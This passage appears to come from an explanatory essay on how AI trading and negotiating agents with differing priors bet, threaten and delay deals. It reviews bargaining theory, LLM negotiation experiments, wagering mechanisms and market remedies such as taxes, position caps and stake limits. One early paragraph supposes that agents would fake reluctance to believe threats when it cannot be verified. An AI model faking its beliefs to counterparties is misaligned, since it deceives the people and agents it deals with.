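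Even then, different priors aren't enough to cause the damage. If the threatener knew that the target's prior was 10%, it would expect a refusal and wouldn't bind itself. By contrast, A and B will make their bet on interest rates even if each knows the other's prior. One could therefore object that the real problem is ignorance of one's partner, and that the choice of a prior is only one part of it. Developers could then concentrate on making agents robust to partners they don't understand. The objector could add that if principals could coordinate completely, they could build one agent together.

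The objection is right about the cause, but principals may be able to coordinate on a few things without revealing everything about their agents. For example, they could agree in advance on a formula that uses data both agents have seen to estimate how likely a threat is to be binding. Averaging the agents' stated probabilities would work less well, because the target of the threat would have a reason to understate its probability.

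Revealing each agent's actual prior would prevent the damage in this example, but it would give principals another reason to distort those priors. Threateners would collect $20 from a target with a prior of 30% but leave alone one with a prior of 10%. Each principal would therefore want its agent to be visibly reluctant to believe threats, whatever the evidence. If threateners couldn't verify this reluctance, agents would also have a reason to fake it.

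### Why persistent optimism can lead to a quick deal

Different priors might also slow ordinary negotiations. A common explanation of strikes and lawsuits is that each side expects its bargaining position to be strong later, so no deal today can satisfy both. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz (2003) shows that this reasoning can fail when the negotiation has many rounds.

In Yildiz's model, two players divide a dollar. In each round, a randomly chosen player makes an offer, and the other accepts or rejects it. The dollar loses value after each rejection. Making the offer is an advantage because rejecting it wastes some of the money. The players have different priors about who will make future offers, and these priors are common knowledge.

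Suppose two players are dividing a dollar that shrinks by 40% after each round, and each is certain it will make every remaining offer. If there are only two rounds, each expects to take everything in the second, when 60 cents will be left. Each would therefore need at least 60 cents to agree in the first round. That adds up to $1.20, more than the dollar available, so they wait and lose 40 cents.

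With four rounds, the same players agree at once. The table works backwards from the last round, in cents.

| Round | Money left | The least each player will accept | Needed for a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.6 | 0 | 0 | The proposer takes everything |
| 3 | 36 | 21.6 | 43.2 | No deal |
| 2 | 60 | 21.6 | 43.2 | Deal, and the proposer keeps 38.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 38.4 | 76.8 | Deal, and the proposer keeps 61.6 |

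The players are just as optimistic as before, but each now knows that the other will remain optimistic. In round 2, the proposer has to offer the other player 21.6 cents because that player is confident about round 4. This lowers what each can hope to gain by waiting for round 2, so a deal in round 1 can satisfy them both.

To state the general result, let y be the players' optimism about a round, meaning the sum of their probabilities of making the offer in it, minus 1. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of making the next offer and B thinks it has a 60% chance, y is 0.3. Let δ be the fraction of the money that survives each round, and let S be the total that the two players expect to receive, as a multiple of the money left. They can agree in round t if δ × S(t+1) is at most 1, and in that case

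S(t) = 1 + y(t) × (1 − δ × S(t+1)).

The amount in brackets is the proposer's advantage. When the players expect a lot from the future, this advantage is small, so even extreme optimism about making the offer adds little to S. If y is never negative and S lies between 1 and 1/δ in some round, then S also lies in that range in every earlier round, and the players would agree in each of those earlier rounds.

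Yildiz proves that two players will agree immediately, however extreme their optimism, if they will remain optimistic for long enough. How long depends on the cost of waiting. If each round costs 1% of the money, about 70 further rounds are enough. AI agents might exchange that many offers in minutes. The proof also assumes that the players don't change their beliefs about later rounds as they see who makes the earlier offers.

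### When optimism does cause delay

*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) reviews the cases in which optimistic players wait to agree, such as when a deadline is near. Suppose two players have ten rounds to split a dollar, which shrinks by 1% after each round, and each thinks it has a 55% chance of making the last offer. Whoever makes that offer will get all the remaining money, about 91 cents, so each player expects about 50.2 cents from waiting. No immediate split can give both players that much, so they wait until the last round and lose nearly 9 cents. If they are more optimistic and the money shrinks faster, they can lose almost half of it.

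A bet could prevent most of this waste. If each player also thinks it has a 55% chance of making the offer in round 2, they could agree that whoever makes that offer will take everything. Each would then expect about 54.5 cents, and they would waste only one cent. The bet is still speculative, but it replaces a more expensive way of settling the same disagreement.

In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz explained why delay also occurs when the players expect to learn from events. A player who believes its position is strong also expects the evidence to show this and persuade the other side to concede. Each therefore waits for the other to learn, and stops when new evidence changes their beliefs too slowly to make further waiting worthwhile.

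Suppose A thinks it will make 70% of the offers, while B thinks A will make 40%, and each holds its prior about as firmly as if it had seen ten rounds. If each round of delay costs 0.1% of the money, Yildiz's formulas imply that they will wait roughly 28 to 44 rounds before agreeing and lose 3% to 4% of the money. With other priors, the loss can reach about 17%. Agents that update on shared evidence can therefore take longer to agree than agents that never change their minds, even though learning reduces what two gamblers lose by betting.

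Yildiz's review describes evidence for this explanation from human disputes. Yasutora Watanabe fitted a similar model to malpractice cases in Florida. He estimated that, on average, plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning in court at 96%, while defendants put it at 30%. The actual chance was about 50%. The model predicted an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, close to the 7.4 quarters in the data.

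A court can also prevent a settlement, because either party can go to trial without the other's consent. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and expects to come away with $60,000. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 40% and expects to pay $50,000 in total. No settlement suits both, so they spend $20,000 on a trial. If they disliked risk, they could still go to trial but reduce the risk by agreeing beforehand that the defendant will pay less than $100,000 if the plaintiff wins and a smaller, guaranteed amount if it loses.

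Three or more parties can delay agreement even if their optimism never changes. In a model by Ali (2006), periods in which everyone would settle alternate with periods in which they can't. The loss from delay disappears as the time between offers shrinks, so agents that negotiate quickly would lose little.

Hidden priors, which also cause the damage when agents make threats, are likely to be a more serious problem for AI agents. In Yildiz's model, a more optimistic player gets a better deal, as long as the other side knows about its optimism. If priors aren't common knowledge, players have a reason to hold out to appear optimistic. A player may also offer too little because it wrongly assumes that the other side shares its view.

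AI negotiators waste time, but it isn't clear that different priors are the cause. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of them, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal Bayesian players. The delay lost them 21% to 34% of the value that the best possible contract would have created, depending on how patient their instructions told them to be.

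In these negotiations, only the buyer knew how strong demand was, and the instructions gave both sides the same prior about it. The delays are therefore evidence about how models handle private information. The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but lost less value overall, and Liang and Xu interpret this as a search for better contracts. To test Yildiz's theorem, an experimenter could remove the private information, announce a different prior for each agent about who will make future offers, and vary the number of rounds. If the theorem holds for the models, optimistic pairs should delay agreement in short negotiations and settle immediately in long ones.

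## What designs limit harmful betting and keep useful trade?

Different priors can cost AI agents money in negotiations, but nearly all the remedies researchers have developed are for betting. Some change the market and others change the agents, and most also hinder hedging or forecasting.

| Remedy | What it limits best | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A tax on trades | Churn over small disagreements | More expensive hedging |
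| A cap on borrowing or positions | Ruin through repeated losses | Lost hedges, if the cap is too tight |
| Fewer kinds of contract | Speculation of all kinds | Lost insurance |
| Wagering mechanisms | Large stakes on small disagreements | A subsidy from whoever wants the forecast |
| Calibrated agents | Bets caused by overconfidence | Past results to calibrate against |
| Agents that treat offers as evidence | Losses to better-informed agents | Some useful trades refused |
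| Stake limits | The size of any loss | Smaller gains for accurate agents |
| Shared priors | Bets between the agents | Mistakes that all the agents make together |

### Taxes and limits

A tax on trades works like an exchange's fees, except that a government can return the revenue to the public. A small tax is therefore a reasonable way to reduce frequent trading over small disagreements. It would hardly affect A and B, who would keep betting on a rate cut until their combined tax reached 30 cents.

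Any flat tax high enough to stop A and B from betting would stop useful trade first. The company that hedged against the Federal Reserve's decision bought its contracts at 52 cents. If it is as averse to risk as a Kelly bettor, it would pay at most 71 cents for even the first contract, so a combined tax of about 19 cents would end its hedging.

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) compared a tax with other restrictions in a simulated economy. Two people share a fixed total income, and in each period chance decides who receives two-thirds and who receives one-third. They want to insure each other, but each is certain of a probability that may be wrong, so they also bet. Blume and colleagues judged each market by the true probability, and looked at the worse-off person under the worst combination of beliefs between 0.45 and 0.55. The table converts their results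 into the steady income that would be equally good for that person, as a percentage of half the total income.

| Market | True probability is 0.50 | True probability is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts on every outcome, no restrictions | 93.5% | 78.6% |
| The same, with a tax on trades | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| The same, with borrowing capped at two years' average income | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| Risk-free loans only | 99.5% | 96.0% |

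The tax and the tight borrowing cap do about equally well when the true probability is 0.50. At 0.45, people need larger trades to hedge, and the tax makes these expensive. The tax also slows recovery for people who have lost money. It reduces only how fast people lose wealth, while the cap limits how much they can lose.

The best borrowing cap in this economy is 36% of a year's average income. People with the same, correct beliefs would borrow 33%, so the best cap leaves just enough room for hedging. In one comparison, capping borrowing at two years' income instead of 16 made the mistaken person's consumption less than half as volatile but bond prices about four times as volatile. A regulator that judged the market by price stability would therefore reject the tighter cap, even though it helps the people in the market.

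Neither rule transfers easily to a prediction market. The tax in the simulation rises with the square of the change in a person's holdings, so an agent that split one order into ten equal parts would pay a tenth as much, unless the exchange taxed the total over a longer period. Kalshi's users pay in advance, so the nearest equivalent to a borrowing cap is a limit on how many contracts each can hold. A and B want to trade about 61 contracts, and the company needs 60,000. A uniform limit low enough to restrain A and B would leave the company almost uninsured, so the exchange would have to base each trader's limit on that trader's outside risks, which it usually doesn't know.

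### Restricting which contracts exist

Allowing only loans gave the best worst-case result in the simulation. People can still save when their income is high and borrow when it is low, but they can't bet on who will have the higher income next. Suppose one person knows the true probability is 0.50 and the other believes it is 0.55. With contracts on every outcome, the second person's losses are as bad as a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption. With loans only, pessimism leads that person to save more instead of making losing bets.

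Blume and colleagues also proved that when people with different beliefs trade without restrictions, and none ends up with nothing, the outcome isn't efficient under any true probability. Efficiency would require the ratio of what an extra dollar is worth to one person to what it is worth to another to be the same in every state at a given date. Bets make this ratio vary, because each person arranges to be richer in the states they consider more likely.

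This result doesn't justify banning most contracts. If everyone's beliefs lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the unrestricted market does better than the one with loans only. The simulation also suits loans unusually well, because total income never changes and bad luck soon passes. Saving wouldn't protect a company that one event could ruin. The people in the simulation also never learn. Blume and colleagues expect learning to make the unrestricted market more attractive, though not always the best choice.

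A regulator could instead judge contracts one at a time. Posner and Weyl (2012), in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, propose an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines. To judge a contract that pays if an event X happens, the agency estimates how many people would lose income if X happened, what other insurance they could buy, and how much they would pay for the new contract. It then estimates the harm from speculative demand, which can come from disagreement about X, from avoiding regulations or taxes, or from exploiting investors who follow crude rules of thumb. It approves the contract if the gain from insurance is larger than this harm.

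Demand from disagreement is the hardest part to predict. Posner and Weyl would predict it from data on past products, how prominent X is in public discussion, and a survey of professional forecasters. They reason that people can't use a contract to speculate if the forecasters agree on what it is worth. The economist Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for financial innovation*, objects that the real FDA has a clear definition of a good drug and an objective way to test for one, randomised trials, while a financial agency would have no equivalent of either.

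The survey partly answers Cochrane's objection, because an agency can at least measure the spread of forecasts. AI would also make this easier. The agency could ask several models for their average probabilities and estimate how much agents built on those models would bet. But forecasters tend to disagree most about events with few precedents, including some of the disasters that people most need to insure against. The agency would also have to approve or reject each product as a whole. It would probably approve an interest-rate contract because many companies need it, and A and B could then use the contract for their bet.

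Posner and Weyl's argument also suggests the milder rule of letting a market operate only as fast as anyone can use its prices. They think little would be lost if most shares traded daily or even weekly, while electricity markets may need to react within seconds. Slower trading would reduce churn. The two copies of a model that traded because their answers varied at random would lose a seventh as much per year if they traded weekly instead of daily. Slower trading would mainly hurt hedgers who can't wait.

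### Wagers that produce a joint forecast

Wagering mechanisms use disagreement rather than suppressing it. Each agent reports a probability and stakes money on it. When the outcome is known, an operator scores the reports and pays the agents according to their scores and stakes. The operator also produces a joint forecast by averaging the reports, giving more weight to those with larger stakes.

One common score is 1 − (1 − q)², where q is the probability the agent gave to what happened. An agent does best on average by reporting its real belief. If the Fed cuts rates, A scores 0.91 for its forecast of 0.7 and B scores 0.64 for its forecast of 0.4. If it doesn't, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.84.

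Luo and colleagues based their wagering system on an older design, the weighted-score mechanism. It pays each agent

wager × (own score − average score of all agents, weighted by their wagers).

If A and B each wager $1, A wins 13.5 cents from B if there is a cut and loses 16.5 cents to B otherwise. Each expects to gain 4.5 cents based on its own probability of a cut. The bet is still speculative, but it also produces a joint forecast of 0.55.

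Luo and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this design. First, it guarantees honest reports only if agents wouldn't revise their beliefs after seeing the others' reports. An agent's score counts for more when the others wager more, so if large wagers by the others are a sign that a rate cut is coming, the agent gains by reporting a higher probability of a cut than it believes. The assumption suits agents that differ only in their priors, but not agents with private information.

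Second, each agent wagers either the maximum or nothing. An agent that expects to beat the average can always raise its expected payout by wagering more, while one that expects to do worse would lower its expected payout by wagering anything. The operator therefore learns which agents consider themselves better than average, but not by how much.

Luo and colleagues changed the payout to

wager × (own score − baseline − c × wager),

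where the baseline depends only on the other agents' reports and wagers, and c is a constant that the operator chooses. Honesty is now the best policy even for an agent that would learn from the other reports, because nothing it reports can affect the baseline. The last term makes large wagers costly. If an agent expects to beat the baseline by an amount D, its expected payout is D × wager − c × wager². This is largest when the wager is D/(2c), the expected advantage divided by twice the cost constant. If D is negative, the agent does best to wager nothing.

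With c = 1/2, the value used in the experiments, the best wager equals D, so small disagreements lead to very small bets. If A's probability is 0.7 and A knows that B will report 0.4, A expects an advantage of 0.3² = 0.09 and wagers 9 cents. If A's probability were 0.6, the advantage would be 0.2² = 0.04 and the wager 4 cents.

Luo and colleagues attached a small neural network to each language model to set its wagers. The network used past payouts to learn when its model was likely to do better than the others, while the language model stayed the same. They compared the results with those of centralised methods, which can read every model's internal state or private documents.

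| Test | Wagering mechanism | Best centralised method | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model, one of which has the relevant abstract: correct answers | 87.0% | 87.8% | 71.7% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions: correct answers | 81.2% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Four copies, BayesX forecasts: average error in points | 9 | 4 | 33 |
| Twelve copies, BayesX forecasts: average error in points | 24 | 5 | 41 |

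Luo and colleagues conclude that their mechanism matches centralised methods. The first two rows support this conclusion, but the last does not. In BayesX, only one copy sees the evidence. That copy always made the largest wager, but the eleven others probably each wagered a little, and their uninformed forecasts together affected the result.

The operator may also have to pay a subsidy, because if a confident agent wagers a lot against others that wager little, their losses won't cover its winnings. Luo and colleagues proved that the operator's loss has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of agents or the size of their wagers. With the settings from the experiments and wagers in dollars, the limit is 50 cents a question. Doubling c halves this limit but also halves every agent's best wager. The subsidy can also give careful agents with a common prior a reason to take part. By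 the no-trade theorem, they would have none in a purely zero-sum mechanism.

### A choice between two flaws

The operator must also choose the baseline. One option is the average of the other agents' scores, but this allows arbitrage, a profit whatever the outcome. For example, if A and B have made equal wagers, a third agent can make such a profit by reporting 0.55, halfway between their reports.

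| | If the cut happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A's and B's scores | 0.7750 | 0.6750 |
| Score for reporting 0.55 | 0.7975 | 0.6975 |
| Third agent's advantage | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The third agent is in the same position as the broker that bought the contract from B and sold it to A. The older weighted-score mechanism has this flaw too. If each of the three agents wagered $1 in that mechanism, the third would make a sure profit of 1.5 cents. In the version with c = 1/2, the third agent's largest sure profit is about 0.025 cents.

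The second version averages the others' predictions and then scores that average. The baseline is the score for 0.55, so the third agent gains nothing by reporting 0.55. But this version doesn't reward accuracy consistently, because an agent can expect to earn more when a competitor's prediction improves by the agent's own belief, and it should expect to earn less.

Luo and colleagues prove this with an example that also works for a rate cut. Agent 1 gives a cut a probability of 0.5. Agent 2 is certain of a cut, and agent 3, whose wager is twice as large as agent 2's, is certain there won't be one. The average of agent 2's and agent 3's probabilities, weighted by wager, is 1/3. If agent 2 adopts agent 1's view, the average falls to 1/6, which is further from 0.5. By agent 1's estimate, agent 2's error had partly cancelled agent 3's, so correcting it makes the average less accurate and raises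 agent 1's expected payout.

The two versions gave similar results in the experiments. The second seems safer if outsiders can join freely, since a program could search thousands of questions for disagreements and collect a small sure profit from each.

### Changing how agents bet

A calibrated agent's probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.7 occur. In one test with four models, Luo and colleagues calibrated only Google's Gemma 2, and its average loss on medical exam questions fell by about half. Calibrating all four raised the accuracy of their joint forecast from 81.2% to 82.5%.

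Calibration makes bets smaller but doesn't always prevent them. Two of the overconfident copies of Llama described earlier would each expect to gain 40 cents from betting on opposite answers. If their confidence matched the 70% of answers they get right, each would still expect to gain 20 cents. To avoid the bet, a copy has to take the other's answer into account. The other copy is the same model with the same information, so it is just as likely to be right. Each copy's chance of winning is then one half, and its expected gain is zero.

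An offer is harder to treat as evidence when it could reflect either a different prior or different information. Suppose B values the contract at 50 cents, and A offers to buy it at 65. Either A has good news, which would raise B's valuation to 80 cents, or A merely has a more optimistic prior. If B assigns probability x to A having good news, it should value the contract at 50 + 30x cents. It should therefore sell at 65 cents only if x is below one half, and at 55 cents only if x is below one sixth.

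An agent that is too suspicious will refuse good trades, including the company's hedge. Galanis links this problem to the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. Market makers in bond futures profited from privileged knowledge of customers' orders, and the market was very illiquid. Galanis suggests that if everyone knows insiders can tell which assets are distressed, others may stop trading just when some holders most need to sell. If trading stops, the price also becomes uninformative. A hedger could reassure the other side by disclosing the risk it wants to insure, but this would reveal private business information.

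A stake limit is the simplest protection because the principal doesn't need to know whose probability is right. Suppose A's principal lets it stake at most $5 of its $100 on any question, instead of the $33.33 given by Kelly's rule. By A's own belief, its expected gain falls from $9.09 to $1.36. If 0.55 is the true probability, the cost of the added risk to a Kelly bettor falls from $4.86 to about 10 cents. That is a much larger fall proportionally, because the cost of the risk shrinks roughly with the square of the stake, while the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the stake.

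Stake limits do little to reduce churn, since an agent can make a small bet every hour, so a principal could also set a monthly budget for fees, data and computing. Both limits would fit easily into the rules that customers approve for agents like Public's.

### Instructions that change the size of bubbles

Principals can also tell agents how to reason. Ouyang and Sui tested this in their simulated stock market, where every share was worth 14. They chose 20 patterns of reasoning, such as following trends or buying an overpriced share to resell it, from research on bubbles. For each pattern, they used one instruction to encourage it and another to discourage it, and they gave every agent in a market the same instruction.

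| Pattern of reasoning | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 16.96 | 16.96 |
| Belief that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following trends instead of news about value | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Disposition to fear losses more than value gains | 14.09 | 16.80 |
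| Recognition that other traders disagree | 16.78 | 16.25 |

These figures are almost certainly average prices, since the paper compares them with the share's value of 14. Ouyang and Sui describe them as scores for the agents' reasoning, but those scores run only from 0 to 1.

Encouraging agents to follow trends raised the overpricing from about 3 units to more than 8, and discouraging it halved the overpricing. Discouraging agents from extrapolating past prices worked better and brought the price down to 14.73. Strengthening a bias can also help. Agents told to fear losses kept the price closest to 14. Instructions about disagreement had no significant effect in either direction, and neither did an instruction to be less confident.

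Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such "cognitive guardrails" in commercial trading agents. Their evidence only partly supports this. The results concern prices, so they don't show whether the agents made fewer bets or lost less money. The instruction against following trends also directed the agents to the share's constant value, which they already knew, but nobody can give an agent the true value of a real share or the true probability of a rate cut. All the agents in a market also received the instruction together, whereas a principal who adopted it alone would have a cautious agent trading against others that still followed trends.

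### The cost of making agents alike

Developers could go further and give their agents the same prior, for example by having them all consult one forecasting model. A and B would then have no bet to make, and the broker could no longer profit from the gap between them. The agents could keep their private information, though they would still need to take each other's offers as evidence.

However, making agents more alike also makes their mistakes more alike. Suppose 1,000 agents with $100 each all think the Fed has a 0.7 probability of cutting rates, and outsiders will sell them as many contracts as they want at 55 cents, each paying $1 if the Fed cuts. The agents no longer bet with each other, but if they follow Kelly's rule, each spends a third of its money on the contracts. If the Fed doesn't cut rates, they all lose that third to the outsiders, whereas bets between agents with different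 priors move money from one principal to another.

Ouyang and Sui's markets show the same danger. The typical pricing error of GPT-4o mini fell from about 10 units to 7 when its copies shared the market with another model. DeepSeek V3's error rose from almost zero when it traded only with its own copies to 1.4 units in mixed markets. Using a single model everywhere works well if the model is good, but developers may not find out whether it is until they have deployed it.

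Prices also carry less information when agents think alike. Copies of Llama, for example, made strongly correlated errors. Luo and colleagues tested four different models on medical exam questions. The best model was right 79.8% of the time, and the joint forecast from all four models' wagers was right 81.2% of the time. That forecast combined differences between the models, which four copies of the best model would not have had.

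As in Hirshleifer's examples, how much this loss matters depends on whether anyone can act on the information. Posner and Weyl doubt that new financial products usually provide information of that kind. Less accurate odds on a football result would do society almost no harm, but a worse forecast of interest rates could lead companies to make worse investments.

Agents can avoid some harmful bets without becoming alike. They can first share their documents and data. If they still disagree, they can submit their forecasts to a wagering mechanism, with stakes of a few cents, and use the joint forecast when they trade with larger sums. If they wager equal amounts, A and B would both trade on 0.55 and have no reason to bet further. Their principals would have to require them to use the joint forecast, because A would still believe 0.7 and expect to profit by ignoring it.
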